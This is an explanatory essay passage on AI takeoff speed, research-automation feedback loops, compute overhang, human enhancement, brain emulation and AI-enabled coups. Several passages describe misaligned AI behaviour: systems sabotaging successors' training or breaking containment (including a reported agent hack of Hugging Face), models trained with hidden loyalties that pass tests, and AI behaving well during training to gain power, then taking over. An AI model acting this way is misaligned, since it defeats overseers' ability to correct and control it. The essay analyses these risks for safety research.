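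The product is above 1 if one extra point, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, raises research productivity by more than about 15 percent. At this threshold, doubling efficiency roughly doubles research effort, which is just enough to keep progress going at the same rate.

For comparison, they roughly estimate the actual effect. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain.

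The 9 percent figure is probably too high for the period as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, and making engineers faster speeds up only part of the research. But the figure is an average over more than a year, and the newest models probably add more per point than earlier ones did. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

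The 15 percent threshold is also uncertain. It is based on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, but the paper also cites an estimate of tenfold growth, and one of 2.5-fold growth for the main phase of training at the largest scale. If research effort still triples every year, tenfold growth would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, below the estimated 9 percent, while 2.5-fold growth would raise it to about 18 percent. The gap between 9 and 15 percent is therefore some reason to doubt that an acceleration had begun by mid-2026, but little evidence that one was far off.

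Even a self-sustaining loop might affect only some abilities. It requires AI to get better at improving algorithms, a task whose results computers can check quickly. Software and mathematics might then advance much faster than work whose success is harder to measure, and the economy as a whole might hardly speed up at first.

### Efficiency and capability

The standard model also treats a large number of weak researchers as equal to a few strong ones. Tadepalli points out that on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible, so his model separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much work a given amount of computing power can do on those tasks.

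In this model, an explosion requires both AI efficiency and AI capability to improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its tasks more and more efficiently, but the work still has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the company has to spread the same number of automated researchers over all of them.

Each requirement has its own version of r, and both must be above 1. Tadepalli compares the yearly growth in efficiency, about 2.5-fold, with the yearly growth in research staff, about 2.4-fold, and gets an r of 1.07 for efficiency. This means that doubling the total amount of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly above the minimum twofold gain needed to keep the loop going.

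Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of the tasks that make up AI research. Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. He combines it with data on how long different tasks take people, and estimates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do about 60 percent of the work that previously only people could do. This gives a return of 3.45, well above the threshold.

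Because these inputs are uncertain, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values. Both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, as it had the lower return in 80 percent of the simulations. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the result, more than everything else combined. His sources' estimates of that rate range from 9 percent a year to more than threefold a year.

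The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so an explosion could be less likely than his results suggest. It also treats AI with better judgement than any human researcher as only more efficient at the same task, which could understate the chance of an explosion. And because the model assumes that people always keep some of the tasks, it cannot describe what would happen if AI took over all of them.

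Tadepalli suggests that governments wanting to slow AI progress should limit gains in efficiency before gains in capability. On his central estimate, reducing the return on efficiency by about 6 percent would prevent an explosion in the model, however fast capability improved. But the return could plausibly be as high as 2.52, which would require a reduction of about 60 percent. To set such a limit, governments would need efficiency figures that AI companies do not currently publish.

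## Arguments over whether speed makes the outcome worse

Suppose an intelligence explosion is possible and people can influence how long it takes. Most writers on AI risk think a takeoff of months would be more likely to end badly than one of years, because a slower takeoff gives researchers, governments and rival developers more time to react. But people can waste that time, and waiting has its own dangers.

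### Time for safety research

Cotton-Barratt and Ord set out the case for a slow takeoff in 2014. At the time, safety researchers had to guess what form advanced AI would take, which meant much of their work might have been about the wrong kind of system. In a slow takeoff, they would spend years with systems close to the dangerous ones and could aim their work at the real problem. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought this might make the work several times more valuable.

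They gave even more weight to the number of people who would start working on safety. If everyone could see powerful AI coming, public concern might match or exceed concern about climate change, and the total amount of safety work might grow "perhaps hundreds of times". Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, so new researchers couldn't do everything at once, but a longer takeoff also leaves time for more steps in sequence. Both figures are guesses, and the larger one assumes the public would respond strongly.

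AI Impacts argues in *Cruxes for overhang* that extra time is most useful when it comes late, because researchers working just before the dangerous systems appear have stronger models to help them and a clearer idea of what they are dealing with. Adding a year to the takeoff should therefore help more than adding a year before it.

People might not use the time well, however. Every year in which AI improves without a disaster makes the warnings look more alarmist, and hospitals, banks and ministries that depend on AI will resist scaling it back. A sharp threshold can focus attention. For example, physicists on the wartime atomic bomb project calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. A long series of small improvements offers no such obvious moment for review.

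Commercial success could also make companies less willing to pay for safety. If precautions add 10 percent to costs, a small laboratory run by worried researchers might accept them more readily than a trillion-dollar company with shareholders to satisfy. But a slow takeoff also leaves more time for minor accidents with weaker systems, which could frighten customers and regulators into demanding precautions. Complacency is a good reason to doubt that safety work would grow by a factor of hundreds. It would make a slow takeoff worse than a fast one only if people became so dependent on AI that they could no longer stop a system they knew to be dangerous.

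A more direct challenge is that AI could do the safety research itself. If AI made capability and safety research ten times faster, a one-year takeoff would contain ten years' worth of each, and calendar time would matter much less. Altman wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that safety progress should increase relative to capability progress. In a fast takeoff, this ratio could matter more than the number of months. But the two kinds of research may not speed up equally. A company can quickly find out whether a change makes its model better at programming, but it may need much longer to learn whether a model that behaves well in tests would also behave well with real power. People would also have to decide whether to trust safety research done by the systems whose safety is in doubt, and they would read it no faster than they do now.

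Cotton-Barratt and Ord noticed that a slower takeoff might require sacrifices. AI modelled closely on the brain would probably be harder to understand and control than AI with a clear internal design. But a system whose design nobody can understand may also be less able to improve itself, which makes a fast takeoff less likely. They suggested that people should perhaps prefer the brain-like approach for this reason. That would be a mistake if the harm from the loss of understanding outweighed the benefit of a slower takeoff.

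### Institutions that keep their old speed

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine all the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 happening within ten years. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. Astronauts walk on the Moon in 1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that he believed they would have taken a much riskier course if they had had only 24 hours to decide.

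If everything sped up equally, history would follow the same path, only sooner. But technology would speed up while human thought and many institutions would not. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the last century's changes at their normal pace with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Some delays come from rules. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and it held the meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results.

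MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people should prepare for faster progress because some problems will arrive before trustworthy superintelligence does. Agreements to share power, for instance, may be possible only while nobody yet knows who will come out ahead. They explicitly do not argue that faster progress would be worse than progress at the usual rate. It could bring cures and abundance sooner, and they expect superintelligent advisers to help with some decisions.

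Uneven acceleration is most dangerous when a threat can move faster than the defence against it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, whereas people have to manufacture, transport and inject a vaccine. In computer security, AI could help attackers and defenders at a similar pace because both work mostly with software, although companies may still be slow to approve and install repairs. Another danger is that models that can help design pathogens might appear before developers have adequate safeguards against misuse.

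If slow experiments and slow adoption limit AI's effect on the world, they would also limit the danger. AI might also surpass people in a few fields, such as mathematics and hacking, long before the rest, which would give society more time. These delays protect better against new weapons and machines than against software, which an attacker can copy and use at once.

Even a slow takeoff might be too fast for institutions to handle comfortably. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, written by a group that includes Kokotajlo, recommends that the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy would roughly double every year during this slowdown, and only 8 percent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. Governments would struggle to keep up with that too,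 but they would have ten years to pass laws, see some of them fail and try again, and voters could replace a government that handled the transition badly.

### Oversight of automated research

As AI systems take over AI research, people could lose the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that misaligned systems could then sabotage the training of their successors or break out of containment, as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

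A company that automated its research slowly could still end up with nobody who understood its systems, so the underlying problem is automation. Speed makes it worse by leaving less time to examine each system before the next one appears. If a thorough safety evaluation takes three months and a new generation of AI appears every year, the evaluators can finish long before the next one arrives. But if a new generation appears every three weeks, four more will exist by the time they report, each partly designed by the one before. The company could wait for every evaluation to finish, but the takeoff would then no longer be fast.

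AI systems might be able to do the checking at machine speed, but nobody yet knows how to make them do it reliably. Recent systems have also been harder to oversee than earlier ones. Moving slowly would not guarantee safety either. Engineers are more likely to understand a new model that differs only slightly from the last, but a long series of small risks can add up to a large one.

### Rival developers and the balance of power

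Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected a slow takeoff to leave many organisations with powerful AI, because developers would license their systems and competitors would have time to catch up. This would change the existing balance of power less than a fast takeoff would. It would also make humanity less dependent on any one system, which might behave well only until it was strong enough to turn on its makers. Cotton-Barratt and Ord still thought it unclear whether many powerful systems would be better overall.

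A fast takeoff could destroy the balance of power among companies, states and branches of government, which can check one another only while none can vastly outthink the rest. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and a rival that expected this might threaten or attack it first. A small group inside a country might also use AI to seize power.

AI could spread to rivals quickly enough to prevent this. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites an estimate that openly available models are four months behind the best closed ones. That lead is small at today's pace, but if progress became ten times faster and the delay stayed the same, it would equal more than three years of progress at today's rate. The delay might shrink if ideas leaked faster, or grow if the leader kept its best systems secret.

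Having more developers also creates more chances for a fatal mistake. If ten developers each had an independent 2 percent chance of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance of at least one failure would be about 18 percent. This might still be safer than a single developer with a 10 percent chance, if the other nine could contain the failure. But if one failure were enough to kill everyone, perhaps because the system released a pathogen, every additional developer would add to the danger.

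Competition could also make each developer less careful. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI has years to prove profitable, which gives more companies a reason to compete. Even well-behaved AI might not stop a reckless newcomer, since a system that respected human independence might also let people build dangerous systems. In a fast takeoff, humanity might instead depend on the competence of one team.

### Losing influence without a sudden jump

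*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control without any sudden jump in AI capability and without any AI plotting to seize power. It attributes the fact that economies and states serve people partly to people voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly to the need for human labour, which is easier to overlook. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. If AI did the work instead, most income would no longer go to workers, so human wants would have less effect on what the economy produced. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

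Each loss of influence would make the next one harder to resist. Companies could use the profits from replacing people to influence laws and public opinion. Workers and employers would invest less in skills they expected AI to take over, which would make people easier to replace. Living standards might rise for a while and hide the change. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people could no longer afford basic necessities.

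AI could replace people just as thoroughly after a fast takeoff, so the argument of Kulveit and colleagues doesn't show that speed is harmless. One cause they list is that AI may develop faster than regulators can adapt, which a faster takeoff would make worse.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who are losing their jobs and influence might organise against AI, and a large enough movement could slow or reverse its adoption. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect economic pressure to overcome political and cultural efforts to protect people's role. No one has yet measured whether resistance or economic pressure would be stronger.

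Jedlička's objection can support either a slow or a fast takeoff. Political movements need time to organise, so a slow takeoff would give resistance a better chance. But he also expects the approach of advanced AI to provoke serious social conflict, perhaps before the most powerful systems exist. A decades-long transition could prolong that conflict.

### Whether holding back would cause a faster jump later

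Some argue that slowing AI now would lead to a faster and more dangerous takeoff later. If governments stopped companies from training larger models while factories kept making chips, unused computing capacity would build up, which researchers call a compute overhang or hardware overhang. When the restriction ended, companies could use all the accumulated chips at once, and AI might improve in weeks as much as it would otherwise have improved in years.

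In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) described an early version of the argument, which he had presented with Carl Shulman. If hardware is the main obstacle to human-level AI, the first such system will need nearly all the computing power its builders can afford, so they will have to wait for more chips before they can run many copies. If software is the main obstacle, chips will keep improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. Once researchers find those ideas, they can immediately run many copies, or much faster ones. Sandberg concluded that a late explosion would probably be sudden, that society would be unprepared, and that developers would have a strong incentive to neglect safety in order to be first.

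Altman gave the same reason in 2023 for preferring to reach AGI early. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that Altman then rushed to build far more computing hardware, which undermines his stated reason for hurrying but doesn't refute the argument.

Their main reply is that progress might not stay gradual even if AI already uses all the available hardware. An AI that needed a large share of the world's computers could discover better algorithms and chip designs, which might soon make it possible to run thousands of faster systems. A modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb, so they think AI could become much more efficient. If training an AI takes more computing power than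 running it, the end of training would also free many chips to run copies.

According to AI Impacts, a restriction on training leads to a sudden jump only if it ends abruptly or someone evades it, and if developers can then catch up with where they would have been without it. They probably couldn't catch up completely, because developers learn from each training run how to do a larger one, and a pause would also deprive them of revenue and help from better AI tools. Governments could reduce the danger further by raising the limit in steps.

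*Against "argument from overhang risk"* distinguishes the claim that an overhang makes a pause less helpful from the claim that it makes a pause harmful. Anyone who wants to justify racing ahead has to defend the second claim, which is true only if the later jump adds more danger than the pause removed.

The joint delay recommended in *AI 2040* could make a later takeoff faster, because it would hold back software while computing power continued to grow. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that computing power would increase about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. By 2040 it could take less than a day. Each country would then have reason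 to fear that the other might secretly start one, and might be tempted to go first.

How much harm this would do depends on what would have happened without the agreement. Forethought notes that if an explosion was already 99 percent likely to cause human extinction, making it faster could add little to the danger. But if a shortage of computing power would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10 percent, the agreement could make matters much worse.

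The plan relies on each country placing its data centres where the other can destroy them in response to cheating. Forethought doubts that a government would order such an attack, because it would expect to lose its own data centres in return. Forethought leans towards initially stopping the growth of computing power and letting software improve slowly, although it is unsure which method is safer. Software can leak to secret projects more easily than chips can, and large models with readable reasoning may be safer than smaller models without it. The overhang argument is therefore much stronger against limits on using chips than against limits on making them.

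### Weighing a safer transition against a longer wait

A slow transition also leaves people exposed for longer to other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* argues that after decades of delay, rather than centuries, these dangers will outweigh the benefit of waiting longer. Agreements to go slowly may also break down, as many arms-control treaties have.

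A calculation with invented figures shows how this trade-off works. Let p be the chance that the transition itself destroys humanity, h the chance each year that something else does, and T the length of the transition in years:

chance of survival = (1 − p) × (1 − h)<sup>T</sup>

Suppose a fast takeoff lasts one year and has a 10 percent transition risk, while a slow one lasts twenty years and has a 5 percent transition risk.

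| Yearly risk from other dangers | Survival with the fast takeoff | Survival with the slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 89.8% | 91.3% |
| 0.5% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

The slow takeoff is safer when the yearly risk is below about 0.28 percent, and the fast one is safer above that. At 0.5 percent, the slow takeoff would have to reduce the transition risk to about 1 percent, instead of 5, to be as safe as the fast one.

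The answer depends on how much the extra years reduce the transition risk, how large the other dangers are during those years, and how much a successful transition would reduce those dangers afterwards. The formula counts other dangers only until the transition ends, which amounts to assuming that superintelligence then removes them. If superintelligence made no difference to them, people would face the same yearly risk from them on both paths, and the slow takeoff would always give the better chance of surviving the same twenty years because its transition risk is lower.

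The yearly risk could also depend on the speed of takeoff. During a slow takeoff, weaker AI might help doctors stop a pandemic or help a terrorist start one. A fast takeoff might increase the risk of war by making rivals fear falling permanently behind.

Most of the safety benefit might also come in the first few years. If three years were enough to reduce the transition risk to 6 percent, the chance of survival would be 92.6 percent, assuming a yearly risk of 0.5 percent from other dangers. That is higher than for either the one-year or the twenty-year transition. The calculation counts only survival, so it leaves out the benefits people lose by waiting and the possibility that humanity survives but loses control of its affairs.

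## Arguments over whether human leadership makes the outcome better

A slower takeoff gives people more time, but the result also depends on who is in charge. In a human-led transition, the leaders could be people with enhanced intelligence, digital copies of people, or ordinary people who control powerful AI. Supporters of these routes think human values are safer in a human mind than in a machine that someone has to align from scratch. Critics reply that enhancement may come too late and that people with so much power can do terrible things.

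### Vinge's case for intelligence amplification

In 1993 Vinge argued that amplifying human intelligence was probably a much easier road to superhuman minds than pure AI. Evolution had already solved the hardest problems, so engineers could build on a working mind instead of having to understand what a mind is and then build one. He thought amplification was already happening, mostly unrecognised, whenever people got better at finding and sharing information. For example, someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test of the time.

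Machine learning has weakened this argument, because developers turned out not to need a theory of the mind. They often cannot explain how their own systems work.

One of Vinge's own suggestions also shows how an advantage from amplification can run out. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of people and computers. In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won such a tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. A person leads such a team only while contributing something the machine lacks, though people may stay useful for longer in work with less clearly defined goals than chess.

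Vinge had hoped to find that amplification was clearly safer than AI, but admitted that he had not. He warned that enhancing individuals "creates a rather sinister elite", given humans' inherited aggression. He also doubted that enhanced people would remain themselves. A mind that lived indefinitely would have to keep growing, he argued, and might eventually feel little kinship with the person it had been. This is a problem for those who favour enhancement on the grounds that it starts from human values. A few extra IQ points would hardly change what someone cares about, but the far larger enhancement needed to match a superintelligence might.

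### Embryo selection

The best-studied biological route is embryo selection. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A laboratory can read the DNA of each and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants on a trait. The parents then implant the embryo with the highest score. On average, this raises the trait by

gain = i × s

Here s is the standard deviation of the predicted trait among siblings, which measures how widely their predictions spread. The number i is how many standard deviations the best embryo is above the average one. This number is about 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred, so each extra embryo helps less than the one before.

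Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, concluded that selection alone could have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years, with larger effects building up over generations. They used a spread (s) of 7.5 IQ points, which assumes that genes account for half of the variation in IQ and that the score captures all of their influence.

Real scores capture much less. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical essay, cites an estimate, from a large study of siblings, that even an ideal score of the usual kind would explain 14 percent of the variation in IQ. The best score it discusses explains 4.9 percent. Nucleus Genomics, an American company, claims that a model it announced in September 2026 does better. The table applies the formula to these assumptions.

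| Assumption | Gain from 5 embryos | From 10 | From 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of IQ variation is genetic and the score captures all of it | 8.7 points | 11.5 | 18.8 |
| Nucleus's claimed accuracy | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
| Ideal score, from the sibling study | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 |

The 14 IQ points Nucleus advertised are the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), the company's own white paper puts the gain over an average embryo at half that. A 2019 paper in *Cell* had estimated about 3 points from ten embryos. Nucleus tested its model on siblings of European ancestry and measured "IQ" with a short reasoning test from the UK Biobank, a medical database. An advertising watchdog recommended that the company stop implying it can accurately pick out the smartest embryo, and Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society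 for Reproductive Medicine considers this kind of screening unproven and advises clinics not to use it.

Parents can buy embryo screening anyway. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) describes another company, Herasight, that screens for height, longevity and IQ as well as disease.

The practical gains are smaller than the formula implies. A typical IVF cycle yields about five usable embryos, and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, accounted for such losses in two groups of real patients and found gains of only 0.39 and 0.68 IQ points with the scores available in 2016. Scores have improved since then, but the losses remain. For comparison, when a person takes an IQ test twice within a month, the two results differ by about 8 points on average.

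Small average gains can still matter for research because they have a larger effect on the number of people with very high scores. If every child gained 7 points and the bell curve kept its shape, about four times as many would score above 145, a level that roughly one person in 740 reaches today. If only a tenth of families used selection, the number would rise by about a third. That might help science over a generation, but it would not let people keep up with an AI that improved every few months.

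Much larger gains would require iterated embryo selection, which Carl Shulman described in 2009. Scientists would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, use these to make new embryos, and repeat the process. A dozen generations of selection might take a year or so instead of centuries. The reference article *Iterated embryo selection* says this could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations and might even be a path to superintelligence. For IQ, five standard deviations would be 75 points.

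The main obstacle is that nobody can yet reliably make human eggs and sperm from stem cells. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* warns that the method may not be feasible for decades and that the effects of going so far beyond the normal range are unclear. Polygenic scores come from ordinary people, so they are weak evidence about minds that no human has ever had. A child conceived by any of these methods also has to grow up, so an embryo selected today would not be a 25-year-old researcher until about 2052.

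### Brain–computer interfaces

Brain-computer interfaces could in principle help adults, which would avoid that wait. In 1993 Vinge thought a direct link of even 100 bits per second would be very useful to people disabled by strokes. He estimated that a connection to the optic nerve could carry about a million bits per second, but it would require extremely precise electrodes and a detailed understanding of how vision works. Adding a new channel would be harder still, and he suggested the electrodes might have to be present while the brain was developing in the embryo.

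The medical part of this forecast has largely come true. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, put its first device into a patient in January 2024, and he used it to move a cursor by thought. Other groups have decoded text from the brain signals of paralysed people trying to speak. These devices restore lost abilities, but none has made a healthy person more intelligent.

Faster connections may not do so either. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that the eyes already carry information into the brain very quickly, and that the hard part is making sense of it. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second, although their senses take in far more. If they are right, even Vinge's 100-bit link would carry information faster than its user could think or act.

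An implant might avoid this limit by doing some of the thinking itself. But the more it did, the harder it would be to say that a person was leading, and the implant would need aligning like any other AI.

### Halting AI to make people smarter

Yudkowsky and Soares want people to become more intelligent before anyone builds a superintelligence. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods will have goals nobody chose and will kill everyone. Alignment would therefore have to succeed on the first attempt. They call for an international treaty to supervise advanced chips and stop the development of more capable AI everywhere, which goes much further than the voluntary pauses some AI companies adopted in 2026.

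A halt would prevent the disaster without solving alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that today's researchers can solve it, because the field cannot find out that a plan is wrong before it is too late. More intelligent people might see in advance that a plan would fail, and might be less inclined to fool themselves. They would also have ordinary human motives from the start.

An obvious objection is that enhancing human intelligence would take decades. If the new researchers have to be born first, the treaty must last at least 25 years, through many changes of government, while knowledge of how to build AI spreads. No known treatment gives healthy adults a large, lasting gain in intelligence, though someone might discover one. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the length of the wait doesn't matter if the alternative is near-certain death. They could still argue for the halt if enhancement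 failed, but someone would then have to solve alignment another way before they could hope to end it.

Enhanced people might also be better at building dangerous AI. Bostrom accepted in *Superintelligence* that enhancement would bring machine intelligence sooner, but he still favoured enhancement because more intelligent people should be better at recognising the danger and preparing for it. His argument seems plausible for a society with a working treaty, but without one, a company could hire the most gifted of the new generation to win the race.

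### Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation would copy an adult mind. Scientists would preserve a brain, scan it in enough detail to trace every neuron and connection, use the scans to work out how each part behaves, and run the resulting model on a computer. If the model were accurate, it would have the original person's memories, character and values. Nobody would have to define human values or even understand how the brain produces them. Bostrom mentions two other possible advantages: we know better what to expect from human minds than from AI, and the takeoff might be slower.

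An accurate copy would still be a person in very strange circumstances. Whoever controlled the computer could pause it, edit it, or run a thousand copies and delete those that refused to cooperate. An emulation that ran a thousand times faster than a living brain would experience a year in less than nine hours. Someone who was decent before the scan might not remain so after experiencing a few centuries in these conditions. Early, inaccurate copies might also suffer badly.

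In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson described a possible economy of emulations, or "ems". Because companies could copy a skilled worker as easily as a file, they would mostly use copies of the few hundred most productive people. Competition among copies would push wages down to what it costs to run them. The economy might double every month or so, making it about 4,000 times larger in a year. Biological humans would lose their jobs. Those who owned shares or property could become rich, while those who owned nothing would depend on charity. Hanson thought this era might last only one or two calendar years.

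This transition would be human-led in that human minds would make the decisions, but it would be very fast, and almost everyone alive today would take no part in it. The emulations would have human values, but only those of a small, unusual group that employers chose for their productivity. Hanson expected the emulations to respect biological people's property because they would rely on the same laws themselves. That is a lot to expect, since the emulations would soon control nearly all the wealth and military power.

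Bostrom worried more about what would happen if research on brain emulation only partly succeeded. Before scientists could copy a whole person, they might learn enough about the brain to build AI that used some of its methods. A push for emulation could therefore lead to brain-like AI that lacked any person's values and would probably be hard to understand and control.

He also pointed out that emulation might only postpone the main danger, because a society of emulations could build artificial superintelligence. If going straight to AI has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and the transition to emulations has a 5 percent chance, starting with emulations is safer only if it reduces the later risk from AI to below about 5.3 percent. Fast, experienced emulations might manage that, but competition between them could also make them more reckless in the second transition.

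The science of mapping and simulating brains is at an early stage. In 1986 biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons, but no simulation yet reproduces everything the worm does. In 2024 the FlyWire collaboration published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A simplified simulation based on the map correctly predicted how some feeding and grooming circuits respond. In 2025 another group published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, roughly one five-hundredth of the whole.

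A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's. Researchers from Harvard and Google collected 1.4 petabytes of data by imaging one cubic millimetre of human brain, and the whole brain is about a million times larger. A wiring map also leaves out much of what a simulation needs, such as how strongly each connection acts and how it changes with learning. AI could speed up the work considerably, but if emulation needs help from very advanced AI, it will probably come too late to lead the transition.

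### How a few people could seize power

Since neither enhancement nor emulation is close, most proposals for the near future rely on ordinary humans staying in control of AI. This requires obedient systems, which would also be useful to someone planning a coup.

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) explain the danger in *AI-enabled coups*. Until now, even a dictator has needed soldiers, police and officials to seize or hold a country, and they can refuse. In 1991, for example, a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because some troops would not attack the crowds around the Russian parliament. If AI systems did the fighting and the administration, their commander would need the consent of fewer people.

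This could happen, for example, if a head of government replaced soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to the leader. Each step might look like ordinary modernisation, and the leader might order it openly and legally. By the time a court or parliament objected, there might be nobody left to enforce its decision.

Someone inside an AI company might also train a model to obey the law in every test while staying secretly loyal to a particular person or group. If that model then helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Governments and armies might adopt these systems without knowing whom they served.

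A few people might also get access to abilities that nobody else has. The leaders of the first company to automate AI research could have the equivalent of millions of expert strategists, hackers and weapons designers while everyone else was still using weaker models. A fast takeoff makes this more likely because it magnifies small leads.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers and governments agree on rules before such systems exist. AI should refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, whoever gives the order, and military AI should obey the law instead of a single commander. Developers should let outsiders examine models for hidden loyalties and should prevent their own senior staff from tampering with the models. They should also share powerful capabilities with several independent bodies, such as legislatures and courts, and governments should buy military AI from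 more than one supplier.

These safeguards would make a coup harder, but they have limits. A government with a parliamentary majority can change the law that its AI must obey. Investigators may fail to find a loyalty that a skilled insider has hidden well. Sharing dangerous abilities also makes misuse easier. An AI that can refuse its owner's orders is, to that extent, less under human control, so developers have to decide in advance which refusals they want.

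A human coup could also lead to an AI takeover. According to a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, the plotters would have to trust AI with real power and could hardly use human staff to monitor it, so a misaligned system would have an excellent opportunity to keep that power. The comment adds that if an AI did seize a country and hand it over as instructed, this would be evidence that alignment was working.

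### Comparing a human takeover with an AI takeover

Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, though many people assume the opposite. He calls his essay, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough note.

Davidson first compares the average human with the average AI. Evolution favored people who were selfish when they could get away with it, and everyday life often still rewards this. Developers can watch an AI closely throughout training and reward it for honesty and kindness. He thinks current models already live up to human moral standards better than most humans do.

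But the average AI would not be the one that took over. People know roughly how much human values vary but far less about the values of future AI. Suppose we could score values on a scale where humans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, AIs average a better score of 1 with a standard deviation of 3, and anyone below −2 would seize power if they could. With normal distributions, the average human usurper would score about −2.4 and the average AI usurper about −3.6, even though AIs score higher on average overall. These numbers are invented, but Davidson makes the same point with a graph.

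He then questions his own graph, because whether an AI seizes power may depend less on how good its aims are than on whether it accepts correction and respects other people's rights. Even an AI with excellent aims might take over to pursue them. A takeover would therefore show that developers had failed to make the AI correctable, but it would be weaker evidence that they had failed to give it decent values.

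The people most willing to seize the world are likely to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. They may also be sadistic or vengeful, and Davidson thinks an AI is less likely to be either, because developers would have no reason to train it that way. An all-powerful ruler would have less need to harm people, but a sadistic one could still do so for pleasure. Davidson adds that a superintelligent AI would be less likely to ruin the future through stupidity, though a human ruler who took such an AI's advice would have the same advantage.

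The argument is weakest when it extends from today's chatbots to future systems. Davidson concedes that developers will probably train later models mostly on automated tasks, such as programming, where the reward depends on results. This could produce drives to make steady progress and use resources well, which have little to do with kindness. He still expects such an AI to create considerable value by human standards, even if it wasted much of the future's potential.

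Many people who replied to the essay on the forum LessWrong were less hopeful. In the discussion *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter argued that a capable AI would behave perfectly during training whatever its goals, because that would be the best way to gain power, so its good behaviour would reveal very little about those goals. Others pointed out that AI systems trained by trial and error often pursue goals their developers never intended, and that these goals might be meaningless to humans. Davidson expects AI to think in roughly human concepts, but an AI could understand kindness without caring about it.

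Another reply is that human rulers need other people, since even a tyrant usually wants to be loved, admired or feared. Rulers also sleep, grow old and die, and each has only one body, which an assassin can reach. Their heirs may be kinder. An AI has none of these weaknesses and could make many copies of itself.

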